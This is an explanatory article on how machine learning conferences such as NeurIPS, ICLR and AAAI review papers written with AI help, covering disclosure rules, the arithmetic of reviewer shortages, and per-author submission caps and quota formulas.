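# Peer review of research papers written by AI: reviewer load, disclosure rules and the ethics of publication

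## How conferences review papers, and what counts as machine-written

In peer review, other specialists judge a research paper before a conference or journal agrees to publish it. The best-known venues in machine learning are three annual conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each receives thousands of papers a year and relies on unpaid reviewers, many of whom have submitted their own papers. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write, edit and answer questions. They can now draft a whole paper, so organisers have to decide how much AI drafting to accept, and reviewers have to judge papers that the named authors may not have written.

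### One paper's path through NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December. Researchers who wanted to present a paper there had to register an abstract by 4 May and upload the full paper by 6 May (official calendar, NeurIPS, 2026). The main-track handbook allows nine pages of text and figures, plus references, appendices and a compulsory checklist covering topics such as reproducibility and research ethics (NeurIPS, 2026). Researchers also choose a contribution type. Most choose "General", but reviewers get separate guidance for other types, such as papers of proofs or negative results.

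Review is double-blind, meaning that reviewers do not learn the authors' names and authors do not learn the reviewers'. The two researchers remove their names from the paper and the code, leave out the acknowledgements and cite their own earlier work as if it were someone else's. If they slip, they risk desk rejection, in which the organisers reject a paper without basing the decision on a full set of reviews. Reviewers could still find out who wrote a paper, since authors may post a version with their names on it online. NeurIPS simply tells reviewers not to look for it.

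Reviewers then bid on the papers they would like to read. The organisers exclude conflicts of interest, such as joint authorship in the last three years, and use the bids to match papers to reviewers. A paper's panel consists of its assigned reviewers and its area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision.

NeurIPS (2026) scheduled reviewing for its Evaluations & Datasets track from 29 May to 25 June, on the same timetable as the main track. Each reviewer rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. A 6 is for a technically flawless paper of groundbreaking impact, a 5 is a plain accept, and a 2 is a reject, for instance because of technical flaws. Scores of 3 and 4 are borderline, and reviewers are meant to use them sparingly. The scale has no midpoint, so even an undecided reviewer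 must lean towards accepting or rejecting.

Reviewers also give a separate confidence score from 1 to 5. Only those who enter a 5 state that they carefully checked the mathematics and other details, while those who enter a 3, "fairly confident", state that they did not. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, and in its reviewing guidelines NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers of theory papers to examine the core arguments, not every line. A paper can therefore get good scores without anyone having worked through its proofs.

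Meanwhile the area chair chases late reviews, sends back poor ones and finds emergency replacements. In 2026, according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), area chairs also had to write an initial meta-review, a short synthesis of the reviews, before the authors replied. It can signal that the paper is heading for acceptance, or for rejection unless the reviewers have grossly misread it. Most often it lists the concerns that the authors must answer. NeurIPS told area chairs that they were "effectively making a promise" with such a list, because authors can safely ignore any complaint not on it. However, answering everything on the list does not guarantee acceptance.

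The two researchers saw their reviews on 22 July. They could respond and report new results, but they could not upload a revised paper. The handbook caps each rebuttal at 10,000 characters, but this limit mattered much less after NeurIPS (2026) told authors in a July newsletter that they could post several comments, up to 3 August. The reviewers and the area chair then talked privately for another week, and the area chair wrote a final meta-review. Area chairs are supposed to give more weight to the reviewers' comments than to their scores, and if they want to overrule a unanimous panel, they must give the authors a justification as thorough as a full review. A senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs, helps keep their standards consistent. The program chairs, the organisers who set the conference's rules, resolve the hard cases and make the final decisions.

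Authors heard the result on 24 September, 141 days after the deadline. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names. If a paper is rejected, its authors choose whether to make the reviews public. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid main-track submissions, or 24.52%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

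### Why conferences, and how other outlets compare

In most sciences, researchers present early work at conferences and publish the finished work in journals. In computer science, the conference paper is the publication, and hiring committees count it as one. The usual explanation is speed, since a conference decides by a fixed date, whereas a journal can ask for repeated revisions. Speed matters a good deal in a field where NeurIPS treats work that appeared online after 1 March as "contemporaneous" with a paper submitted in May, so reviewers may not reject the paper for comparing badly with it. But the fixed date also means that every paper needs its reviewers in the same few weeks, and that a conference rejects a promising paper that needs three more months of work, where a journal might have asked for changes.

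The easiest way to share a paper with other researchers is to post it as a preprint, a public version that has not been peer reviewed. Most machine learning preprints go to the arXiv server, which CERN Courier (2026) says has long been the main channel for circulating physics, mathematics and computer science papers before review. The barrier to posting is low, though MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that first-time contributors need an endorsement from an established author.

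Workshops are small meetings on a narrow topic, attached to a conference. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals submitted by would-be organisers. Each workshop then issues its own call for papers and sets its own standard for accepting them. NeurIPS accepts in its reviewing guidelines that ideas in workshop papers may be "only partially supported or in progress". Many workshops are also non-archival, which means that a paper shown there does not count as published and its authors may still submit it to the main conference. News that an AI system's paper has "passed peer review" therefore means rather little until one knows whether a workshop or a main track accepted it.

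Acceptance rates vary even within one conference. NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result. In 2025, its pilot year, the track accepted 40 of the 496 papers that reached full consideration, about 8%, while the main track accepted a quarter. Acceptance rates depend on who submits as well as how strict the reviewers are, so they are a poor way to rank venues by difficulty. Journals are even harder to rank, because they review on a rolling schedule and can make authors revise until the reviewers are satisfied. Some journal papers are also invited to conferences. For its December meeting, NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers already accepted by one of three journals, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

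### What the reviewing is for

In a blog post defending new limits on submissions, the organisers of ICLR 2027 give peer review four purposes. The most important is to choose which findings deserve wide attention, since no one can read everything. Review also improves the work, partly through the comments and partly because authors who expect scrutiny prepare for it. It helps non-experts, who may be making policy or business decisions, see which findings are credible. Finally, it gives institutions an early signal for allocating jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, years before anyone can see a paper's true impact.

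The organisers then separate two judgements that a single score combines. Correctness is whether the paper gives convincing evidence for its main claims. This is mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work. Significance is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important, which the organisers call "entirely subjective" because it depends on a research community's collective taste. A paper can easily be correct without being significant, or significant without being correct. A policymaker who relies on a published result mainly needs it to be correct, while a researcher deciding what to read this week also needs it to be significant.

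The organisers say that AI makes both judgements harder. Current systems let people produce "paper-shaped objects" whose claims they can neither understand nor verify, so someone else has to check whether the claims are correct. The organisers also find that the systems are poor at choosing research questions, even when their output is correct. Among NeurIPS's criteria, quality is close to correctness, while significance and originality together make up the other judgement. Clarity belongs to neither, but it probably used to serve as indirect evidence, because an author who could not explain a method had often not understood it. That evidence is much weaker now that anyone can generate fluent prose.

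### Who wrote the prose, and who did the research

*Project Rachel* (2025) sets out a common distinction between AI-assisted writing, in which people use tools to polish or expand their own ideas and prose, and AI-generated content, which an algorithm produces with minimal human intervention. This distinction conflates who wrote the sentences with who did the research, which may not be the same person or system.

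A machine-written paper is one whose prose an LLM substantially produced, regardless of who did the research. An end-to-end AI paper is a machine-written paper for which an AI system both did the research and wrote the text. Reviewers have already judged papers of this kind. Many other machine-written papers report research that people did.

"Substantially" is hard to define. The most useful attempt comes from the chairs of the 2026 position paper track, who had allowed authors to use AI on the main text only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". They sorted ten uses of an LLM by whether each would break that rule, then ran a text detector (software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a passage) on samples of each (NeurIPS, 2026).

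| Use | What happens to the text | The chairs' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | The LLM corrects spelling, punctuation, grammar and citation format | Clearly permissible |
| Light copy-editing | It smooths awkward sentences without touching the substance | Clearly permissible |
| Heavy copy-editing | It rewords and restructures sentences but keeps claims and reasoning | Borderline |
| Structural rewriting | It reorganises paragraphs or the argument's presentation but keeps the person's ideas | Borderline |
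| Hybrid revision | Person and LLM edit in turns, and both shape the prose | Borderline |
| Translation | It may replace most of the wording but keeps the meaning | Borderline |
| Generation from a plan | It writes a full passage from a person's one-sentence thesis | Clearly impermissible |
| Substantive rewriting | It changes claims, reasoning or framing | Clearly impermissible |
| Original AI passage | It writes new text from a topic, examples or instructions | Clearly impermissible |
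| Human edits to AI text | A person makes minor changes to a passage the LLM wrote | Clearly impermissible |

The chairs separate borderline uses from forbidden ones by whether the content existed before the LLM started writing, not by how many words changed. Translation can change nearly every word and is still borderline, while expanding a human's thesis into a passage is forbidden because the LLM has to supply the reasoning. The distinction is sensible, but nobody can tell from the finished text whether the content came first.

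Some real papers also fit more than one of the rows. Heidari (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, reports writing the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic, then criticised the argument and drafted one full section, a subsection and a further paragraph from points that Heidari supplied. Heidari edited those passages, and elsewhere took some sentences almost word for word from Claude's feedback. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI-text detection, was developed through repeated rounds of human questions, AI responses, human judgement and further AI criticism, and it applies the question in its title to itself. For papers like these, a description of who did what is more honest than a crude yes-or-no label.

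### Three test cases

In the first case, a researcher runs every experiment, then gives her notes and tables to an LLM, which writes the paper. The paper is machine-written, but the research is hers. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) is a milder, real example. It states that the ideas are its authors' own and that AI tools helped to draft, revise and proofread the text. It adds that the process behind a paper "cannot be seen in the text alone", which troubles the position paper chairs. A reviewer cannot tell whether the authors verified every line, or whether the LLM did more than rephrase the text.

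Suppose instead that an AI system finds a proof, and a mathematician works through it and writes it up in her own words. This paper is not machine-written, even though its main contribution came from a machine. It would comply with the position track's rule, which allows AI in the research leading up to a paper. Under the main track's handbook, the author would have to describe the AI's part if it was an important or non-standard component of the method. The label "machine-written" therefore doesn't measure how much AI contributed to the science. Having one accountable human author doesn't settle whether a paper is machine-written either. For *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) chose the research questions and made the final design decisions, while LLMs coordinated the implementation, verified the statistics and drafted the paper. He credits them as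 "full research participants" and lists only himself as author.

Translation is the hardest of the three. Since 11 February 2026 arXiv has required an English version of every paper, and Feder reports that the availability of free translation software decided the matter. ArXiv accepts automated translation if the result is "faithful to the original paper", as Idrissi quotes the policy. Idrissi, a critic of the policy, objects that machine translation garbles the precision mathematics needs. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, partly agrees. According to Slashdot's summary of a report in *Nature*, he calls AI translation "good but not good enough" and advises authors to check it. If an LLM translates a French paper, only the English version is machine-written. That description is accurate about the prose, though it may seem harsh on an author who worked out every step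 of the argument. Unlike in the other two cases, there is a complete human text, so anyone who reads both languages can check the English against it.

### Machine-written is not the same as fraudulent

As that case suggests, calling a paper machine-written does not accuse anyone of fraud. Fraud in research means deceiving readers about the findings or how the authors obtained them, and it existed long before LLMs. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), written by a group drawn largely from academic publishers, distinguishes machine writing from fraud. Its nine classes of AI use include separate ones for language editing, drafting, translation, and presenting AI-generated content as real data. The last is the only use that the association's earlier guidelines recommend prohibiting. ICLR similarly treats false claims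 and fabricated references (citations to publications that do not exist) as ethics violations whether or not an LLM was involved, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*.

Careless use of AI falls between honest use and fraud. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* quotes leftover chatbot text that can get authors banned from arXiv for a year, such as a note that a table's data "is illustrative" and needs replacing with real numbers. A note like that proves that nobody read the text properly before submitting it. It does not prove that anyone meant to deceive, though that may matter little to a reader who relied on the table.

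Authors can also report their results honestly but mislead the venue about how they wrote the paper. Someone who has an LLM write up sound experiments, checks every sentence, and then declares that no AI was involved has made a false declaration without falsifying any science. Whether the venue should reject the paper for this depends on what it asked authors to declare.

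## Why there are too few reviewers, and how much of the shortage AI explains

Each submitted paper needs several reviewers, and machine learning conferences are struggling to find enough of them. These conferences were growing fast before any LLM could draft a paper, and a field that grows quickly runs short of experienced reviewers whatever the cause of the growth. AI may have added to the shortage by making papers easier to write.

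### Submissions and reviewers, year by year

Submission counts vary depending on what is excluded. ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 conference (ICLR, 2026) reports 19,525 valid, correctly formatted submissions. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 19,809, and Pangram Labs, which makes a text detector, found 19,490. These differences hardly matter. Pangram's number and ICLR's 2025 total both come from AI CERTS's *ICLR Spike Highlights Academic Saturation*, a weaker source than ICLR itself. The 2024 total comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed reviews from 2024. The ICML figures come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026).

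The choice of total matters more for AAAI, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. 张 (2026), in *高分拒，低分录？*, a report for the Chinese outlet Leiphone, cites 42,024 submissions for 2027 from the tracker OpenAccept and puts the growth at 77.5%. That rate implies only about 23,700 papers in 2026, so the two 2026 totals must cover different sets of papers. Comparing 42,024 with 29,000 gives growth of 45%, which is probably too low.

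| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7,243 | – | Kusumegi and colleagues |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,672 | – | AI CERTS |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | ICLR |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | NeurIPS |
| ICML 2026 | over 24,000 | about 17,000 | Dudík |
| AAAI 2026 | nearly 29,000 | 28,000 (whole program committee) | Verma |
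| AAAI 2027 | 42,024 (main track only) | – | 张 |

ICLR 2027 is missing from the table because its organisers do not appear to have announced a count. The usual figure of 60,000 is unofficial. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, gave it in a Mastodon post in October, with a screenshot of a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou. Zhou claimed that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all previous years combined. His table starts with 67 submissions in 2013 and ends with 55,972, labelled 2026. That can't be the count for 2026 alone and is probably the running total. If it is, and Zhou is right, ICLR 2027 received more than 55,972 submissions, which is consistent with 60,000. It is unclear whether the 60,000 covers registered abstracts or full papers, and whether it includes papers over ICLR's new submission caps. ICLR plans to release the submissions after it announces decisions on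 9 December, so a firmer count should follow.

NeurIPS does not appear to have announced a main-track count for 2026 either. Growth in its smaller datasets track had slowed sharply by 2025. In *NeurIPS 2025 Official Sharing*, a forum summary of the organisers' posts, the user root gives 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025.

### The arithmetic of the load

The number of people a conference needs follows from a short formula:

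reviewers needed = papers × reviews per paper ÷ reviews per person

At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each and about four for every paper that ICLR did not desk-reject. With 60,000 papers, four reviews per paper and five per person, ICLR 2027 would need 240,000 reviews and 48,000 reviewers. That is 2.7 times the 2026 pool, even with each person writing more reviews. If only the 2026 reviewers took part, each would have to write about 13 reviews.

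In 2026 AAAI removed submissions that broke its rules on matters such as length and anonymity, and sent 22,977 to reviewers, about four-fifths of the total. If ICLR removed the same share, it would still need 38,400 reviewers. Another way to reduce the load is to ask for fewer reviews. AAAI 2027 gave each paper two human reviews and an AI review, rejected some papers at that point, and found more reviewers only for the rest. For 42,024 papers, the first round takes about 84,000 human reviews, half as many as four per paper. The drawback is that authors whose papers are rejected in the first round never get to reply.

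Few people volunteer to review, even for prestigious work. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people, mostly from its lists of past top reviewers, to judge its 2026 workshop proposals, and recruited 353. At that rate a conference would have to send about 139,000 invitations to find 48,000 reviewers, which helps explain why the big conferences require their authors to review instead.

Requiring authors to review doesn't eliminate the reviewer shortage, at least if they review only the minimum number of papers. ICLR requires each 2027 submission to have at least one author who registers to review at least three papers. Anyone who is an author on three or more submissions must review at least six. A paper is exempt if none of its authors has ever had a paper accepted at one of 25 listed venues.

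| Submissions | Reviews they use, at four each | Minimum reviews one author owes |
|---|---|---|
| One paper with a qualified author | 4 | 3 |
| Three papers sharing a qualified author | 12 | 6 |
| Twenty papers sharing a qualified author | 80 | 6 |
| One paper with no qualified author | 4 | 0 |

Co-authors may also have to review, so a large group can supply as many reviews as its papers need. But an author who has already submitted three papers can submit any number of additional papers without having to do more reviews.

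Peer review is short of people who know enough to judge a paper, not of people in general. According to Verma, 75,000 different authors submitted to AAAI 2026, while its program committee had 28,000 members even after AAAI tripled it in a year. In defending its 2027 policies, ICLR argues that a field of constant size should eventually have enough qualified reviewers for every paper, but a fast-growing one has many more newcomers than experts.

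Suppose that a researcher needs two years after a first submission to become a competent reviewer, and that nobody leaves the field. If the number of authors grows by a fraction *g* each year, competent reviewers make up 1/(1 + *g*)² of all authors. With no growth, everyone is competent. At 18% a year, the average growth in NeurIPS submissions from 2020 to 2025, the share is 72%. At 67%, the growth in ICLR submissions from 2025 to 2026, it is 36%. This simple model does not include AI. Submissions are an imperfect stand-in for authors, and if AI lets the same people write more papers, the shortage is worse than these figures.

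NeurIPS had to recruit more of its 2025 area chairs from people who nominated themselves, which brought in more first-timers, and each area chair oversaw about 13 papers. Some experienced reviewers also struggled with new topics that had few established experts. The work per paper may be growing too. The program chairs noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussions with the area chair. The program chairs attributed this to fatigue.

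### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Those who blame AI for the shortage argue that it lets someone produce a plausible paper with little effort, while a specialist, rather than the person who submitted it, must spend as long as ever checking it. If all of this is true, people will submit papers that they would once not have bothered to write, and reviewers will fall behind.

The best evidence that writing now takes less effort comes from Kusumegi and colleagues, who followed authors across 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They built a text detector by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with versions rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They dated each author's adoption of LLMs to the first abstract it flagged, then compared adopters' output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs. Adoption was associated with a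 rise in output of 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (life sciences) and 60% on SSRN (mainly social sciences).

The rise was largest among people for whom writing in English is probably hardest. Depending on the server, it ranged from 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This is what one would expect if the extra papers came from writing becoming easier. It also means that some of the extra load on reviewers comes from researchers whose English used to hold them back, and submitting more papers for that reason is not an abuse of the system.

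Still, the study doesn't prove that LLMs caused the rise. Researchers choose when to start using an LLM, and the detector has more papers to flag when someone is writing more, so a burst of productivity can look like the effect of adoption. The data also end in June 2024. AI systems can now run experiments and find proofs in addition to polishing prose, so they probably save more time per paper today.

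Stephanie Balzer, who reviews programming-languages papers, wrote to a research mailing list in March 2026 about several submissions that she believed were almost entirely AI-generated. They were well written, with formal rules and proof sketches, but they made no sense. She could see this at once, but it still took time to make sure and to justify her verdict. She worried that a reviewer in a hurry might let such a paper through.

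In reply, *AI-generated conference submissions* (Milano, 2026) proposed a standard letter that reviewers could adapt and send without a deep review, even at the risk of missing a good idea hidden in the formalism. This would help because rejecting a paper takes less work than checking it: a reviewer can reject after finding one fatal flaw, but has to look everywhere before concluding that there isn't one. The papers that might be right therefore take the most work, and a standard letter doesn't help with those. Milano was serving on three of the field's four main program committees that year and did not feel overwhelmed by AI-generated papers, so the problem is not equally bad everywhere in computer science.

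Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether polished prose is still a sign of good work. They measured the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM use, but a worse chance among LLM-assisted papers. The pattern was the same when they used reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024 instead of publication. This leaves reviewers with one less quick way to screen LLM-assisted papers, though it doesn't mean that these papers are worse on average.

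Even simple checks can take a lot of labour. In 2026 ICLR ran software that looked up every reference in every submission to see whether the cited work existed. The software raised many false alarms, for instance over foreign titles that authors had translated into English, so at least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference.

But AI can reduce the work of checking papers as well as writing them. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors private feedback before they submit, and ICLR (2026) reports what authors at earlier conferences thought of it. At ICML, 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. At STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 94% of participants found it helpful. These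 are authors' own answers, and they don't establish that reviewers had less to do afterwards. ICLR does not show the feedback to reviewers, so they cannot use it to save time. They may even take longer to judge a paper once its obvious errors have been fixed.

Reviewers could save more effort on proofs. Milano suggests pointing authors to Lean or Rocq, programs that check every step of a proof mechanically. A reviewer who receives such a proof no longer has to work through the steps, but someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper's introduction and decide whether it is interesting. The claim that checking will keep taking a lot of work is the part of the argument about effort most likely to become outdated, first for proofs and more slowly for experiments that take substantial computing time to repeat.

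The claim that the burden falls on the checker is mostly true. Verma points out that many of the unpaid reviewers are graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors who are already overworked. Reciprocal reviewing moves some of the work back to authors, but the most prolific authors have to do little of it, as the table of duties above shows. Authors do risk their reputations, at least at ICLR, which puts names on rejected papers once reviewing is over. That will deter people who know their paper is bad, but not the undergraduates Milano describes, who sincerely hope they have made a contribution. They generate pages of symbols they can't really read because they have learned that serious papers contain such symbols.

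### How much of the growth is due to AI

Submissions to ICLR grew from 67 in 2013 to 7,243 in 2024, an average of 53% a year, and for most of that time no LLM could have written a passable paper. Submissions then rose by 61% in 2025 and 67% in 2026. These rates are only a little above the earlier average, though such growth is much harder to sustain from 7,000 papers than from 67. ICLR itself accepts that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could contribute substantially to it.

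The productivity study allows a rough estimate for the rise from 2025 to 2026. If none of ICLR's 2025 authors had used an LLM, and all of them had adopted one within the year and written 36% more papers, as adopters on arXiv did, submissions would have risen from 11,672 to about 15,900. That is a little over half of the actual increase. This estimate greatly overstates AI's effect in one respect, because many authors had adopted LLMs well before then. It may also understate the effect, because the LLMs of 2025 were much better than those in the study. Kusumegi and colleagues also excluded the core AI subfields, which supply ICLR, to keep the boom in AI research from distorting their results. AI therefore explains perhaps half of the increase, and this evidence doesn't allow a much more precise estimate.

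Organisers of several conferences have noticed that much of the recent rise in submissions comes from papers without a reciprocal reviewer, meaning an author who is qualified, and obliged, to review other submissions. ICLR, one of the few conferences to publish numbers, compared the author lists of its 2026 submissions with its final program committee and found no match for about 20% of them, or roughly 3,900 papers. That count may include papers with an author who was qualified to review but did not serve on the committee.

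About 15% of these papers had a single author, and about 40% had an author who had submitted several papers of this kind. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the group and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. A quarter of 3,900 is about 980, but ICLR's retrospective lists only 779 desk rejections for the whole conference, so the two posts must use different counting methods. The chairs write that many of the papers clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content, but don't say how many.

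These papers took up about 15% of ICLR's reviews. Roughly 2,900 of them reached reviewers and, at four reviews each, they used about 11,700 reviews. If ICLR had rejected them all before review, it would still have needed more than 64,000 reviews. Submissions rose by about 7,850 between 2025 and 2026, and these papers would explain only half of that rise even if all 3,900 had been produced by AI and there had been no such papers the year before. Some were good enough to be accepted, about 450 if the acceptance rates are as ICLR describes.

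The data on unqualified authors don't measure how much AI has increased the output of established researchers, whose papers do have a qualified author. The chairs believe that many such researchers feel pressure to use AI to publish more as jobs become more competitive. A laboratory that goes from five submissions to ten adds 20 reviews to the load.

Rejected papers also add to the load, because many are resubmitted. ICLR 2026 rejected 8,408 papers and authors withdrew another 5,042, and most of those authors were free to try elsewhere. If every submission had a 25% chance of acceptance and authors never gave up, the average paper would go through four conferences and use 16 reviews. At AAAI 2027's acceptance rate of 13%, it would need between seven and eight attempts and about 30 reviews. Real authors do give up, and strong papers get in sooner, but a conference that accepts a smaller share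 of its papers still leaves more work for the next one. This would happen without AI, but AI makes it worse by increasing the number of new papers and making them easier to revise and resubmit.

If the 60,000 figure for ICLR 2027 is right, submissions tripled in a year, and the number of trained researchers cannot have grown that fast. Resubmissions of rejected papers could account for some of the increase. The rest must come from established authors submitting many more papers each, or from a great many newcomers, and AI is the most likely explanation for both. Before the deadline, ICLR's chairs expected the share of papers without a qualified author to be much higher than the 20% of 2026. If they publish the new share, and how many papers the caps removed, it should be much clearer which group is responsible.

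## Limits on how many papers an author may submit

For its 2027 conference, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, of which at most one may have no qualified reviewer among its authors. Newcomers can join further papers if a co-author qualifies, so the one-paper limit mainly affects people without an established collaborator.

One argument for a cap is that reviewers make mistakes. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, describes a "review death spiral" in which noisier reviewing gives authors more reason to submit sloppy papers and hope to get lucky. Someone who submits 20 weak papers, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

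### ICLR's two caps

ICLR's chairs stress that 20 papers is not a reasonable number for one author, because they find it hard to imagine how anyone could contribute meaningfully to that many. They think they could have defended a much lower limit. They didn't set one because junior researchers often can't control which papers the head of their group expects to co-author, and a strict limit at short notice might have hurt those researchers.

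Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to ICLR 2026. Many of these authors had acceptance rates well below the conference's average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The higher cap therefore removes few papers directly, but it also makes the limit on newcomers harder to evade. Without it, one qualified researcher could be named as a co-author on hundreds of newcomers' papers.

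The limit on newcomers would have removed more papers in 2026, though still not many. Of the papers with no author on the program committee, about 1,560 shared an author with at least one other such paper. If these came in separate pairs, the rule would have removed one paper from each pair, or 4% of all submissions. With larger batches, the share would have been closer to 8%. The reduction should be greater in 2027, given the rise the chairs expected.

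The chairs accept that some good researchers will lose out, including established researchers from other disciplines and junior researchers with a backlog of strong papers that got poor reviews elsewhere. A biologist with a long record in biology journals, for example, counts as a newcomer. The rule also discourages newcomers from working together. Five newcomers can each submit a solo paper, but if they submit one paper together, none of them can submit another without a qualified co-author.

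The obvious way round the limit is to add a qualified reviewer as a co-author. The chairs admit that the limit gives these reviewers an incentive to "peddle 'gift authorships'" on work to which they contributed nothing. A gift author has to review in return, but does at most six reviews, however many papers carry their name. The chairs say they are watching for such deals and ask researchers to report them. They will probably miss many, because an outsider can't easily tell a gift authorship from a small but real contribution.

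In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, Shah (2026) objects to fixed caps more generally. Such caps count a solo paper and a large collaboration equally against each author, although each member of a large team is responsible for only a share of the reviewing the paper requires. And when a senior researcher reaches the cap, junior collaborators may be unable to submit their joint work, even if they have submitted very little themselves.

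### Choosing which papers to reject

ICLR flags excess papers when authors register their abstracts, so they can choose which ones to drop. It deletes any papers they withdraw before the full-paper deadline. If an author is still over a limit at the deadline, ICLR rejects excess papers at random until everyone complies. A student can therefore lose her only submission because a co-author had too many.

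Random choice can also reject more papers than necessary. Suppose the cap is two, Ana is an author on papers 1, 2 and 3, and Ben is an author on papers 1, 4 and 5. Rejecting paper 1 alone brings both within the cap, whereas rejecting each author's highest-numbered paper removes two papers, 3 and 5.

Li, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Accept More, Reject Less*, report that many conferences with caps in 2025, including AAAI and the computer vision conference CVPR, rejected excess papers in order of their ID numbers. They looked for a way to choose which papers to reject that would meet the same caps with as few rejections as possible. In a simulation on 11 years of ICLR data, their method reduced desk rejections by up to 19.23%. ICLR had no such cap in those years.

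But fewer rejections aren't always better. The method tends to reject papers that several busy researchers wrote together, as in the example, and paper 1 might be the best of the five. Authors could rank their own papers instead. Shah cites some evidence that they do this well, but also some that co-authors disagree about which of their joint papers is better.

### A quota that charges less for joint papers

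Shah's alternative to a fixed cap is to give every author a budget and count each paper against the budgets of all its authors, taking less from each when there are more of them. The simplest version divides each paper equally, so one with nine authors counts as a ninth of a paper for each of them. But this would make the limit far too easy to get round, because someone with a budget of two papers could submit 18 by adding eight names to each.

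To find a charge that doesn't reward padding, Shah needs to know how much credit lead authors lose when they add names. He uses a model that Hodge and Greenberg proposed in 1981 and that Hagen later checked against surveys in several fields. The model gives the author in position *i* credit in proportion to 1/*i*. On a three-author paper, the shares are 55%, 27% and 18%. With *a* authors, the lead author's share is 1/*H*(*a*), where *H*(*a*) is a harmonic number:

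*H*(*a*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*

Let *k* be the budget and *f*(*a*) the charge to each author of a paper with *a* authors. Working alone, a researcher can submit *k*/*f*(1) papers and gets full credit for each. If she adds names, she can submit *k*/*f*(*a*) papers but gets only 1/*H*(*a*) of the credit for each. Padding gains her nothing if

*k*/*f*(1) ≥ *k*/*f*(*a*) × 1/*H*(*a*), or equivalently *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(1)/*H*(*a*).

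Making each paper count for more toward an author's limit would also prevent padding, but it would restrict genuine collaborators more than necessary. Shah therefore uses the lowest value that satisfies the condition. If a solo paper counts as 1, a paper with *a* authors counts as *f*(*a*) = 1/*H*(*a*) toward each author's limit, or about 0.35 when there are nine authors. Because nobody can submit a fraction of a paper, an author can still gain a little from padding, but never more than one extra paper's worth of credit.

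He then adds a fixed charge that doesn't shrink as the team grows, since everyone listed benefits from the paper and adds to the queue. If *N*₁ is the number of solo papers allowed and *N*∞ is a ceiling that no author can exceed with any number of co-authors, the full rule is

*f*(*a*) = *N*₁/*N*∞ + (1 − *N*₁/*N*∞)/*H*(*a*), with a budget of *N*₁.

With two solo papers and a ceiling of 20, each author of a five-author paper pays 0.49 and can submit four such papers.

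*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year, has adopted a version of this quota because single-author papers rose thirteenfold in one year. Hullman reports that the journal's overall submission rate roughly tripled. TMLR accepts sound papers even if their significance is modest, so authors have less reason to hold back a minor result.

TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* give each author a budget of two units a year, enough for two solo papers or nine papers with nine authors each. A solo paper uses one unit and a nine-author paper uses two-ninths of a unit, so an author who submits one solo paper can also submit four nine-author papers. TMLR doubles the budget for its reviewers and its action editors, who do a similar job to area chairs.

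The next table shows how many papers a year different rules allow an author with a budget of two, if all the author's papers have the same number of authors. The harmonic column leaves out the fixed charge.

| Authors on each paper | Fixed cap | Harmonic quota | TMLR's quota | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 18 |

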